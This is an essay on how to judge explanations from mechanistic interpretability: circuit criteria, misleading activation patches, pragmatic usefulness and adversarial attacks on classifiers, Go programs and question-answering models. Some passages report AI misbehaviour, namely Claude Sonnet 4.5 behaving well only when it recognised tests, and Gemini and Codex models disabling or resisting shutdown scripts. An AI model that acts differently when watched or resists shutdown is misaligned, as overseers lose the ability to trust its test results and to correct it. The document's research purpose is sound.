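Circuits need their own standard because each one is a claim that some components do a job and the rest do not. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed three criteria for judging circuits in a study of GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model from 2019. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the paper attributes most of this behavior to a circuit of 26 attention heads.

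They measure performance by how far the model's score for the right name exceeds its score for the wrong one, averaged over many sentences. They write F(M) for this average when the whole model M works normally, and F(C) for the average when only the circuit C does. They knock out the rest of the model by replacing its activations with averages from similar sentences that contain three unrelated names. They don't set the activations to zero because zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the model may rely on the usual level.

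The first criterion is faithfulness, which requires this difference to be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

Wang and colleagues use an imagined model, M, to show why faithfulness is not enough. M contains two identical parallel circuits, C1 and C2, and gives the right answer if either of them works. F is 1 when the model succeeds and 0 when it fails. A researcher who has found only C1 measures F(C1) = 1 and F(M) = 1. The difference is 0, which is a perfect faithfulness score, even though she has missed half of the mechanism.

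Completeness catches the mistake. It requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the researcher removes the same components from both. For every set K of components in the circuit, this difference should be small:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

The symbol \ means "without". If K is the whole of C1, the researcher's circuit has nothing left and scores 0, while the model still has C2 and scores 1. The difference is 1, so C1 alone is incomplete.

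The model as a whole is always faithful and complete, but it explains nothing. Minimality therefore requires every component in the circuit to matter. For each component v, there must be some set K of other components in the circuit that makes this difference large:

|F(C \ (K and v)) − F(C \ K)|

In the imagined model, removing one component of C1 from the full pair changes nothing, because C2 still works. If the researcher removes C2 first, removing the same component changes the result from 1 to 0. So the pair of circuits is minimal, even though removing any single component from it does no harm.

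Real models have this kind of redundancy. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that copy the right name in GPT-2, other heads took over the copying. Completeness also can't be checked fully, because the 26 heads in their circuit form about 67 million sets. Wang and colleagues instead sampled sets at random, removed whole groups of heads and searched for the most damaging sets. Their circuit passed the first two tests but failed the search. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) later turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits.

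An attack could not have revealed the second circuit in the imagined model. Since the two circuits are identical, an input that fools one also fools the other, and the attack succeeds whether the model has one circuit or both.

### A patch that opens an unused path

The leap-year programs show that a claim about a mechanism needs internal evidence, but not that current internal tests can supply it. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues found a way that activation patching, one of these tests, can mislead.

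The problem arises when researchers patch a direction, which is a mixture of neurons, instead of a whole component. They do this because networks often seem to store a concept across many neurons. Distributed alignment search can find a promising direction automatically by adjusting the mixture until patching it has the desired effect on the output.

Makelov and colleagues give an example with three neurons. The network receives a number x and should return the same number. The first neuron holds x, the second always holds 0 and the third holds x. The output is

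output = 0 × (first neuron) + 2 × (second neuron) + 1 × (third neuron)

Only the third neuron carries the signal. The first is disconnected, since nothing uses its value. The second is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but its value never changes.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1, so that the neurons hold 1, 0 and 1, and on 5, so that they hold 5, 0 and 5. She then patches the value from the second run into the first, along the direction that mixes the first two neurons equally. The first neuron differs by 4 between the runs and the second by 0, so their average differs by 2, and the patch adds 2 to each. The neurons now hold 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used the difference in the disconnected first neuron to switch on the dormant second one, which no input to this network can do. She would see the same output if the first two neurons carried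 the signal.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction the model uses to represent whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. They searched an MLP layer, which processes each token separately, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Wang and colleagues had found that the MLP layer contributed little to the task. The table shows how far each patch reduced the correct name's lead over the wrong one. A value above 100% means that the wrong name scored higher on average.

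| What they patched | In the MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches had a similar effect, as expected if the direction carries the information. In the MLP layer, removing a part that cannot influence the output by itself eliminated most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly helped the model. A direction with a stronger effect existed even after the layer's weights were replaced with random ones.

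Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and see these results as simply facts about how networks spread information over many neurons. They also question the check in the second row of the table. When it is applied to the third neuron in the small example, which does carry the signal, the output falls from 5 to 1.8, so the check would reject a correct explanation. However, their calculation leaves the remaining part of the direction shorter. The formula for patching assumes a direction of normal length, and rescaling the remaining part to that length brings the output back to 5. Rescaling also gives 5 for the misleading direction, so the check cannot distinguish the two in this small network.

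Wu and colleagues' other objection is stronger. The patch in the MLP layer made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several components often share one signal, so a component is important if patching it consistently removes half of the correct name's lead over the wrong one, even if the answer rarely changes. A researcher who required a high interchange accuracy would have rejected this direction, but might also reject components that contribute meaningfully to the answer.

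The test by attack largely avoids this problem, because an attacker changes only the input and the network produces every activation itself. A strange enough input may still activate a pathway that ordinary inputs do not, especially if a program searched for that input. An attack also would not expose the mistake about the MLP layer. GPT-2 does use the position of the repeated name, so an attack built on position could succeed even if the researcher had attributed that information to the wrong layer.

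### When many explanations pass the same test

A test can also work as intended and still leave too many candidate explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could count the candidates. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm for XOR could check that at least one input is 1 but not both. Another could check whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is.

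They ran every possible circuit in this network by itself, and 85 reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as simple logical operations that fit the activations, and found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate results. They found 159 placements with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

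As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but adding tasks beyond about four didn't reduce it further.

These circuits had to pass only a test of faithfulness. Also requiring completeness would probably exclude some of the 85, such as a circuit that leaves out a working duplicate. It would not obviously narrow down the 159 placements, which had already passed a causal test. Méloux and colleagues also report that choosing the simplest candidate still leaves more than one.

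It is uncertain how much this applies to language models, which must use their neurons for far more than computing XOR. Méloux and colleagues answer that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why. They also tested a larger network, which tells handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

This result is worse for the test by attack than for the inner tests. All the surviving explanations predict the same output for each of the four possible pairs of inputs, so no attack with those inputs could rule out any of them. The inner tests at least ruled out the circuits and placements that failed. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers can either demand stricter criteria or accept several explanations, as long as each allows them to predict and control the network. Accepting several explanations means giving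 up the claim to have found the mechanism.

### Stand-ins for the network

Some evidence that seems to come from inside a network comes from a second network trained to imitate part of it. Researchers use the second network because single neurons are hard to interpret and its features are easier to label. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations from a small number of active features. A transcoder uses such features to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input. Ladner and Althoff call both of them interpretable replacement networks in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), and ask whether the features stay the same when someone rewords a sentence.

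In the opening example, a sentence about growing a culture most strongly activates features related to pathogens, and a safety auditor would refuse the request. After a small change of wording, the most active features relate to workplace culture, and the auditor would allow it.

They measured the effect in five families of language models by comparing the 20 most active features before and after rewording. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Replacing one word with a synonym left an overlap of 0.27 in the worst layer for GPT-2's autoencoders, meaning the lists shared eight or nine of their 20 features. The overlap for GPT-2's transcoders was much higher, at 0.70. When another language model reworded the whole sentence, the overlap for the autoencoders fell to 0.05, or about two shared features.

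Some of this instability comes from the language model itself. GPT-2's next-word prediction changed for 21% of the single-synonym changes, and a faithful stand-in should change too. Ladner and Althoff therefore also measured the gap between the stand-in and the layer it imitates. They used formal verification, which proves an upper limit on the gap for every input in a defined set, including untested ones. In GPT-2, the gap grew in the later layers. Retraining one autoencoder to keep the gap small cut the proven limit by about 90%, but even then only two or three of the 20 leading features were guaranteed to survive rewording.

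The paper is therefore evidence against trusting labels read from a stand-in, which is a narrower conclusion than its title suggests. It does not test activation patching or causal scrubbing on the original network. In a test by attack, the attacker runs the real network, so a poor stand-in cannot create a false success, though it can suggest bad hypotheses. The 21% figure also suggests that the base rate of success may be high. If one harmless synonym often changes the next word, an attack that only has to change the next word can succeed with little help from an explanation.

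### Circuits in unfamiliar conditions

Tests on the original network also have a weakness, because replacing the signals outside a circuit changes the conditions inside it, an effect Geng and colleagues call context distortion. To measure how often it makes the faithfulness score misleading, they compared pairs of equal-sized circuits that automatic search methods had found in trained language models. Even when the replacement signals came from real prompts, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

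The choice of replacement can greatly affect how reliably a score ranks circuits. In one task, the model must complete a range of years with a year later than the first. Geng and colleagues altered a published circuit for this task and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The worse circuit scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements were signals from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Two other formulas for the score had the same weakness, so a better formula alone would not solve the problem.

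Geng and colleagues judged circuits by how often the circuits' answers matched the intact model's on new prompts. When the replacements came from real prompts, choosing the wrong circuit usually lowered the match rate only slightly, by about one or two percentage points on average for the circuits that the search methods had found. But to obtain a circuit's answers, they also had to replace the signals outside it with signals from other prompts, so even their standard of comparison involves some distortion. They also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being its mechanism.

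In 60 of their 100 cases, Geng and colleagues could correct such rankings by restoring the original signals in about 5% of the groups of outside connections. A circuit's score can therefore depend on a few signals that its description leaves out. This is also a reason for caution about activation patching and causal scrubbing, because an activation that is normal in one sentence may be quite abnormal in another. However, the experiments did not test either method as a way of confirming an explanation.

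An attack on the whole network avoids this distortion because it leaves every component in place. But the distortion can still enter earlier, when the researcher works out what to predict. If she runs the circuit alone to see which inputs it gets wrong, she has to replace the signals from the rest of the network, and those replacements may cause the failures she finds. She can avoid this by deriving the attack from a description of what the circuit does, but the attack then tests that description rather than the exact list of components.

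## The view that usefulness matters more than truth

Makelov et al. and Wu et al. examined the same patch in GPT-2 and disagreed about whether it revealed anything. Someone who wants to make networks safer may not want to wait for such disputes to be settled, and can instead ask whether an explanation helps people find or fix failures.

The best argument for this view is that usefulness is easier to check than truth. Nobody wrote down how a trained classifier recognises fish, so a researcher who thinks she has worked it out can only test her explanation, and other researchers may reject the test. But if an engineer wants to stop the classifier from labelling shoes "fish", he can count the shoes it still gets wrong, and people who disagree about the mechanism can agree on the count.

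Ayonrinde and Jaburi dispute part of this in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that how well an explanation fits a network is therefore well defined. If so, there is an answer to whether an explanation captures how a network really works. But the fit may still be hard to measure, and the practical argument depends only on that difficulty.

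### Casper's three tasks

Stephen Casper, the first author of the traffic-light experiment, made the practical argument in a series of essays in 2023. He took what he called an engineer's perspective, from which interpretations are good "to the extent that they are useful". He mainly criticized how researchers evaluated explanations. They often judged an explanation by whether it seemed convincing, and some had even proposed persuasiveness as a formal criterion. Others used measurements, but each paper had its own measure, so researchers could pick one that made their method look good.

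To avoid hand-picking bad examples, Casper looked at every paper with "interpretability" in its title at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He thought none of the four tested its method in a way that an engineer would find compelling. But four papers is a small sample, and one of them was theoretical and not meant to introduce a tool.

Casper's example of better practice extends the X-detector case from his survey with Räuker. A researcher thinks a neuron detects dogs and has checked that it responds more consistently to dogs than to other things. Casper considers this evidence too weak because the neuron could be doing something much more complicated. The researcher then removes the neuron, and the network can no longer classify dogs, even in pictures unlike those in its training data, but does as well as before on everything else. Casper finds this satisfactory because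 she has used her interpretation to do something.

People who insist on experiments inside the network would also ask for the last step, an ablation, but they would be more careful about what they concluded from it. The network evidently needs the neuron to recognise dogs, but the neuron might detect muzzles, or pass on a signal that other neurons have computed. An engineer who only wants the network to stop recognising dogs doesn't need to know which of these it does.

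Casper accepts three kinds of task as evidence that an interpretation is worth having. One is to predict how the network will handle unfamiliar inputs, for example by designing adversarial examples or finding trojans, which are flaws that someone planted. Another is to guide edits to the network, such as removing a trojan. The third is to replace all or part of the network with something simpler that does the same job, such as a decision tree or a short program.

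The test by attack is a task of the first kind, and a false explanation can pass it. The false explanation of the second leap-year program predicted every error the program made. It would be less useful for editing the program, because a researcher who believed it would not look for the mistyped number. She could still add a rule at the end that corrected every wrong answer, and an engineer might be content with that.

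In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Casper said he wanted a mix of practical work and basic science. He thought most interpretability research in AI safety aimed at basic understanding and should move towards a balance of the two, partly because practical applications show whether the field is making progress. This is advice about what to work on, and someone could follow it and still think that a good explanation has to be true.

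### Evidence of truth, or a substitute for it

Marks (2025) argues in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that if an insight lets researchers solve a problem that nobody else can solve, even a toy problem, this is evidence that the insight is real. His example of an illusory insight comes from saliency maps, which are supposed to show which parts of a picture mattered to a classifier, such as a bird's eye and beak. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues found that the method gives maps that are just as convincing for a network with random weights, which has never learned to recognise anything, as for a trained one. The maps may have done little more than trace edges.

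Researchers now know to check for this mistake, but Marks points out that such checks tend to come some time after the claims that need them. A practical task avoids the delay, because an illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it. He adds the condition that the method must beat, in a fair comparison, the best alternative that does not use interpretability.

Marks's own work shows why. He and his colleagues wanted a classifier that could tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse a woman, so a classifier trained in the usual way learns to detect gender. Their method, SHIFT, identified parts of a language model that seemed related to gender and removed them, and the resulting classifier identified professions accurately. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies works about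 as well. He worries that SHIFT is only "fancy token deletion", and will keep worrying until someone finds a task where SHIFT succeeds and deletion fails. SHIFT's accuracy is now weaker evidence of insight into the model, because a method with no such insight can do about as well.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) comes closer to treating usefulness as a substitute for truth. The company's interpretability team says it has given up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, partly because progress was disappointing. It now works on "proxy tasks", which give measurable results today and stand in for safety goals that nobody can test yet.

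The Google DeepMind team's main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that Anthropic released in 2025. The model's rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers recorded the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from the model's activations during the tests, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. Their understanding of what was happening in the model was very incomplete, and the Google DeepMind team concludes that useful work does not require deep understanding.

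But the usefulness of the 8% figure depends on whether it is true that the subtraction made the model treat the tests as real conversations. Google DeepMind considers it possible but unlikely that the subtracted difference also contained something related to misbehaviour, and that subtracting it caused the misbehaviour directly. In that case, the 8% would be a poor guide to how the model treats real users.

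Truth still matters in the pragmatic approach. Google DeepMind includes handcrafted adversarial examples among its proxy tasks to test understanding. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says that objective tasks are important for finding true insights, but that true insights are not necessarily useful. He agrees with Marks on the first point. Their main difference is that Marks accepts toy tasks, while the DeepMind team wants each task to track a goal that matters for safety.

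Google DeepMind's advice allows a researcher who has followed her curiosity to choose a proxy task afterwards that fits what she found. This weakens the evidence because the task may not be a severe test. With enough tasks to choose from, she will probably find one on which even a wrong idea seems to help.

Yogesh makes a related objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. A method can improve a chosen measure without teaching anyone how the model works, and one that does reveal something real may still not beat a simple method on a safety task. Yogesh worries that researchers who try to track both usefulness and understanding will end up tracking only usefulness. The Sonnet 4.5 result shows how this could happen, since Google DeepMind itself describes it as control of a model more than understanding.

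Defenders of deeper understanding often argue that it is useful too. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, says that understanding a mechanism can make it much easier to work out what is going on. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, compares AI researchers who think they need no theories to structural engineers who think they need no models of wind shear. But he also says that if his livelihood depended on assessing the risk from a model, he would rely on large-scale adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term and treat interpretability as a long-term investment. Gao and Potts mostly want usefulness judged over a longer period, rather than rejected as a standard.

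In some cases, an explanation is useful only if it is true. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, a follow-up to his essay on applications, Marks imagines two models that behave identically on every input anyone can think to test. One is safe, and the other would do something catastrophic given the chance. No available attack can tell them apart, so an explanation helps only if it correctly describes a difference inside them. He also argues that when a problem is easy to see in a model's behaviour, ordinary training will usually fix it better than interpretability can. If he is right, an explanation that leads to a successful attack may already have provided most of its practical benefit, whether or not it is true.

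### Breaking a network and extending one

An attack is one of the easier ways to use an explanation, because there are far more ways to make a network fail than to make it do something new and do it well. Success at the latter is therefore harder to achieve by luck and should usually count for more.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained a fairly small network, with 1.29 million parameters, to play a game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each is on a target. One bad push can make a level impossible to solve, so planning helps. The training levels were 10 × 10 grids with four boxes each. The researchers then trained a probe to predict from the network's activations which way a box would next move from each square. It could predict moves 50 steps ahead with more than 90% accuracy. When they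 edited the activations to change the probe's prediction, the network acted accordingly in 49.3% of cases. They concluded that the network holds a plan and uses it.

The network could not play on a larger grid, because its final layers accept only a fixed number of inputs. Its core has no such limit, since it applies the same calculation at every square. Taufeeque and colleagues had found that the last layer of the core represents the network's next action. They replaced the final layers with probes that read this action at each square and a simple formula that combined the readings into one move. They fitted the formula to imitate the old final layers on 3,000 ordinary levels and did not retrain the core. They then tried the modified network on a collection of levels of many sizes:

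| Size of level | Levels solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides longer than 10 squares | 64 of 484 | 13% |
| One side longer than 10 squares | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Within the original limits | 221 of 486 | 45% |

On simple zigzag levels, it solved every size up to 15 × 15 but none that were 16 × 16 or larger, no matter how many extra computation steps the researchers allowed.

A success rate of 13% is low, but the original network could not play these levels at all, and random moves would hardly ever solve one. The result is good evidence that the core represents the next action and does much of the planning. It is less clear how much the explanation contributed, because anyone familiar with the network's design would know that the core could handle a larger grid. A useful control would be to train new final layers of flexible size without first looking for the next action inside the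 core. If they did as well, the success would be mostly due to the design.

The extension also doesn't show which algorithm the network uses. Taufeeque and colleagues could not find any place where the network stores the value of each plan, and they suggest, with low confidence, that it does not work by generating several plans and choosing the best. Someone could have built the same extension believing either that the network compares plans or that it gradually improves a single plan. Using an explanation to build something that works can make luck a less likely reason for the success without showing which mechanism is the right one.

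### Hacking's electrons and Laudan's ether

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about whether practical success shows that a theory is true. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), Ian Hacking described an experiment in which physicists looked for quarks by gradually changing the electric charge on a small ball of niobium, spraying it with electrons or with positrons, their positively charged counterparts. He concluded that "if you can spray them then they are real". In his view, people who regularly use electrons to investigate something else have the best possible reason to believe that electrons exist. He was not claiming that physicists' theories of the electron were true, since theories change and two people in the same laboratory may hold different ones.

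Larry Laudan argued in 1981 that success is a poor guide to truth. He listed theories that were successful in their day but that scientists later judged false, including the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric. He also cited the bright spot that Poisson derived from Fresnel's theory and Arago observed. Fresnel took light to be a vibration in an ether that filled space, an idea physicists later gave up. His theory had passed a very risky test even though one of its central claims was false. John Worrall replied in 1989 that physicists kept Fresnel's equations when they gave up the ether, so the theory's success may have been a sign that the equations were right.

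Hacking's argument fits the claim that some component or direction exists inside a network and has an effect. The steering of Sonnet 4.5 is quite close to spraying electrons, because the researchers used a direction in the model's activations to study something else, namely how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test. Pasting a traffic light next to a bee is less close, because the attacker manipulates only the picture. Even when researchers do manipulate a direction, Hacking's argument would show only that they can use it, not that the network does. In the three-neuron network that Makelov and colleagues described, the misleading patch reliably changed the output through a neuron that the network never uses.

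Laudan's argument applies to descriptions of components and of algorithms. "This neuron detects fingers" is a small theory, and so is "the network adds a score for fingers to a score for scales". Either could be false and still lead to successful attacks. The argument is much weaker against the claim that pasted fingers raise the fish score, because that claim stays close to what the researcher observed. It could survive a change of theory about the mechanism, much as Fresnel's equations did.

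### When a false explanation stops working

The main reply to the practical view is that a false explanation may serve for one attack and mislead on the next. Suppose the fish classifier really responds to narrow pink stripes lying side by side, and the researcher believes that it responds to fingers. The two explanations predict different results for some of the pictures she could paste onto a shoe:

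| Pasted picture | Prediction if it responds to fingers | Prediction if it responds to pink stripes |
|---|---|---|
| A bare hand | "fish" | "fish" |
| A hand in a black glove | "fish" | "shoe" |
| A row of sausages | "shoe" | "fish" |

Her first attack, with the bare hand, succeeds. If she then builds a filter that rejects every picture with a hand in it, it will stop that attack but not one that uses sausages. If she tests a repaired classifier with the gloved hand and it labels the picture "shoe", she may think the repair worked when the flaw is still there.

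Someone who holds the practical view can answer that her explanation was not very useful, and that a wider range of tasks would have revealed this. This is fair, because a false explanation is less likely to succeed at every task when the tasks are more varied. But she has to decide whether to trust the explanation before she tries the next task. At that point she knows only that it has been useful so far, and to expect it to be useful again she needs some reason to think it is right about whatever the next task depends on.

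An investigation by Google DeepMind shows how hard this can be to judge. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, was solving a series of maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that its instructions conflicted, since it could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt. The explanation may well be correct for Gemini, but a developer who relied on it to make the Codex models safe would have been wrong.

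## Would the attack have worked without the explanation?

The researcher who pasted fingers onto a shoe gained nothing from her explanation if pasting carrots would also have made the classifier label the image "fish". Her attack would then neither support the explanation nor show that it is useful, whichever of the three views she holds. To rule this out, she needs the base rate at which pasting other objects succeeds, which is high for some networks.

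### Why unguided attacks succeed

One reason is that networks respond to patterns people do not notice. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that many adversarial examples work by changing these patterns. They called a feature useful if it tends to go with the right label, and non-robust if a tiny change to the picture can make it associated with a wrong label instead. To test whether networks learn features that are both, they made tiny changes to ordinary photographs until a classifier gave a chosen wrong label, and stored each photograph under that label. To a person, the new collection looked like badly labelled photographs. But a new classifier trained only on this collection did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs, so the tiny changes must have contained patterns that help to tell the classes apart.

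Later work has limited this conclusion. Preetum Nakkiran soon built adversarial examples from which a new classifier learned nothing useful, so some adversarial examples are probably just errors. In 2023, Ang Li and colleagues found that non-robust features are of little use to networks trained by other methods, which suggests that these features are partly a product of one training method.

The test by attack hardly depends on which account is right. A pasted object's texture, edges or colours may change the scores for reasons nobody has thought of. Predicting which wrong label the network will give helps here too, because such accidental effects should push different pictures towards different labels.

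### A weakness in KataGo that search found first

A long enough search can find a serious weakness without any explanation. KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any person. In Go, a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat KataGo. The second program began with random weights, played against a fixed copy of KataGo, and learned only from its own moves. As it improved, the researchers had it play stronger versions of KataGo. The second program could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to the weights.

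The program first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked this trick with a rule and repeated the training. This time the program learned to capture a large ring of stones that KataGo failed to protect. It won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that did not look ahead. It still won 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 steps of look-ahead per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. The attacking program otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs.

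After the attack was found, KataGo's creator David Wu suggested in a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Go has been un-solved* that the network miscounts the liberties of large rings. KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. The network could count liberties by passing a running total along a group of stones, with each point adding its own liberties. This works if the group branches like a tree, but in a ring the total can travel round and include the same liberties two or three times, so a group in danger seems safe. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe arise in less than 0.1% of games, so training would hardly ever penalise this method.

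Wu's best evidence is that the misjudgement disappears when someone edits a position to break the ring while keeping the stones inside it surrounded. He also found that three other Go programs badly misjudge such rings. He is more than 70% confident that his account is broadly right.

One part of the account has since become doubtful, because the weakness does not depend on a convolutional network. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a Go program they built on a vision transformer, a network that can pass information between distant points in a single layer. This program was still vulnerable to the original ring attack. There is strong evidence that the ring triggers the failure, but the double counting is a claim about an algorithm inside the network, and Wu's evidence for it comes from positions and the program's evaluations of them.

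Knowing the trigger has not been enough to repair the flaw. KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained attacker beat the May 2024 version in 56% of games, even when that version used 65,536 steps of look-ahead per move.

The attack on KataGo shows that an attacker can find a dramatic, repeatable failure without an explanation, but the search used up to 14% as much computing as training KataGo did. A researcher who correctly predicts a failure on her first attempt has done something this search did not. A fair comparison would give the unguided attacks the same number of tries and the same access to the network as the guided one.

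### Attack phrases and control phrases

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, made such a comparison with models that answer questions. They began with integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each part of an input contributed to an output:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the question written as numbers, x′ is an empty question about the same picture, and F is the probability of the model's answer. As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves in a straight line from the empty question to the real one. The formula averages how fast the probability changes with number i along this line, then multiplies that average by the total change in number i.

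Suppose a network multiplies two inputs, which move in a straight line from 0 and 0 to 0.8 and 0.5. The output rises from 0 to 0.4. The slope for the first input is the current value of the second, which averages 0.25 along the line, so the first input contributes 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The slope for the second input is the current value of the first, which averages 0.4, so the second contributes 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. These contributions, called attributions, always add up to the total change in the output.

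The first model answered questions about photographs and was right 61.1% of the time. It correctly answered "very" to the question "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building?" Only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high attributions. When the researchers replaced "symmetrical" with "spherical", the model still answered "very". Across many questions, generic words such as "what", "how" and "there" often had high attributions, while many nouns had low ones. The researchers also replaced the subjects of questions with low-attribution nouns such as "childhood" and "tweet". The model still gave the same answer to 75.6% of the questions it had originally answered correctly.

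The model kept more than half of its accuracy when the researchers deleted every word except "color" from all the questions. It kept 44.3% with no question at all, so most of that accuracy came from the pictures.

Mudrakarta and colleagues suspected that the model uses generic words to decide what type of answer to give, then uses the picture to choose an answer of that type. If so, adding these words should mislead it even when they don't change the meaning of the question. They wrote three phrases of such words by hand and put each at the start of the questions. As controls, they used three phrases made of words that the attributions did not mark as important. The last column comes from a later experiment with a different model.

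| Phrase before the question | Role in 2018 | Accuracy in 2018 (61.1% without a phrase) | Accuracy of Pythia in 2020 (53% without a phrase) |
|---|---|---|---|
| in not a lot of words | attack | 35.5% | 44.7% |
| in not many words | attack | 32.5% | 42.3% |
| what is the answer to | attack | 31.7% | 43.5% |
| tell me | control | 51.3% | not tested |
| answer this | control | 55.7% | not tested |
| answer this for me | control | 49.8% | 46.3% |

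The attack phrases cut the 2018 model's accuracy by 42 points, to 19%. The control phrases, which the explanation did not recommend, cut it by 14 points, to 46.9%. These figures count a question as a failure if any of the three phrases leads to a wrong answer. About a third of the damage would therefore probably have happened without the explanation.

The second model, Neural Programmer, answers questions about tables by choosing a series of operations, such as "take the first row". Integrated gradients indicated that irrelevant words could trigger these operations. "Not", for example, was a trigger for "next", "last" and "min". Four phrases containing such words cut accuracy from 33.5% to 3.3%, while two control phrases cut it to 27.1%. Four phrases have more chances to cause a failure than two, so a fairer comparison uses only two attack phrases, which Mudrakarta and colleagues report cut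 accuracy to 5.6%.

Tracing a single operation revealed another weakness in Neural Programmer. For a question about which nation had won the most gold medals, the model selected the first row of the table, which was correct only because the table was already sorted by rank. Its accuracy fell to 23% on altered tables that other researchers had made.

### Whether three controls are enough

Three hand-picked phrases give little evidence about a base rate. If the attributions were worthless and the six phrases were split at random into attack and control groups of three, the three most damaging phrases would all end up in the attack group one time in 20. Six phrases cannot give a clearer result than this, so the experiment needed more of them.

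The attack phrases also differ from the controls in length and grammar. They contain four to six words, and the controls contain two to four. Length can't explain the whole gap, because "in not many words" did much more damage than "answer this for me", which also has four words. Grammar is harder to rule out, because all three controls are commands that fit naturally before a question, whereas "what is the answer to how many dogs are there" is not good English. Someone who had never seen an attribution might have guessed that an extra question word would confuse the model.

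The last column of the table comes from *Exploring Weaknesses of VQA Models through Attribution Driven Insights* (Halbe, 2020), which tested Pythia on questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. On these questions, "answer this for me" hurt Pythia's performance almost as much as the attack phrases did.

This does not refute the earlier result. Halbe had found that the word "this" had high attributions in a related model, and therefore used the phrase as an attack. Pythia also had less accuracy to lose, since it scored 35.4% with no question. But this result shows that a harmless control for one model may be an attack on another, so researchers need to choose new controls for each model.

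Researchers could get a better base rate by testing several dozen control phrases that match the attack phrases in length and grammar. A program could assemble these from low-attribution words, and the researchers could finalize the list before running the model. Running a trained model on a few more phrases takes little compute.

### Attacks on reading models

The third model that Mudrakarta and colleagues studied answers questions about a paragraph of text. They used an existing attack by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, which adds a sentence to the paragraph that resembles an answer but does not change the correct one. Of 1,000 such attacks, 508 succeeded. When the added sentence lacked a high-attribution noun or adjective from the question, only 37% of attacks succeeded, compared with 60% of the rest. Mudrakarta and colleagues report that attacks were 50% more likely to succeed when the added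 sentence included the important nouns, though by these figures the increase is about 60%.

The attributions therefore helped predict success, but the base rate was about 51%, so a single successful attack would give even a hypothesis that guaranteed success a likelihood ratio of less than 2.

It is also unclear how much of the difference is due to the attributions. A sentence that keeps an important noun usually has more in common with the question, which might be enough to cause a wrong answer. A useful control would keep an unimportant noun instead. Mudrakarta and colleagues turned several failed attacks into successful ones by keeping high-attribution nouns, but in three of the five examples they print, they also moved the added sentence to the start of the paragraph.

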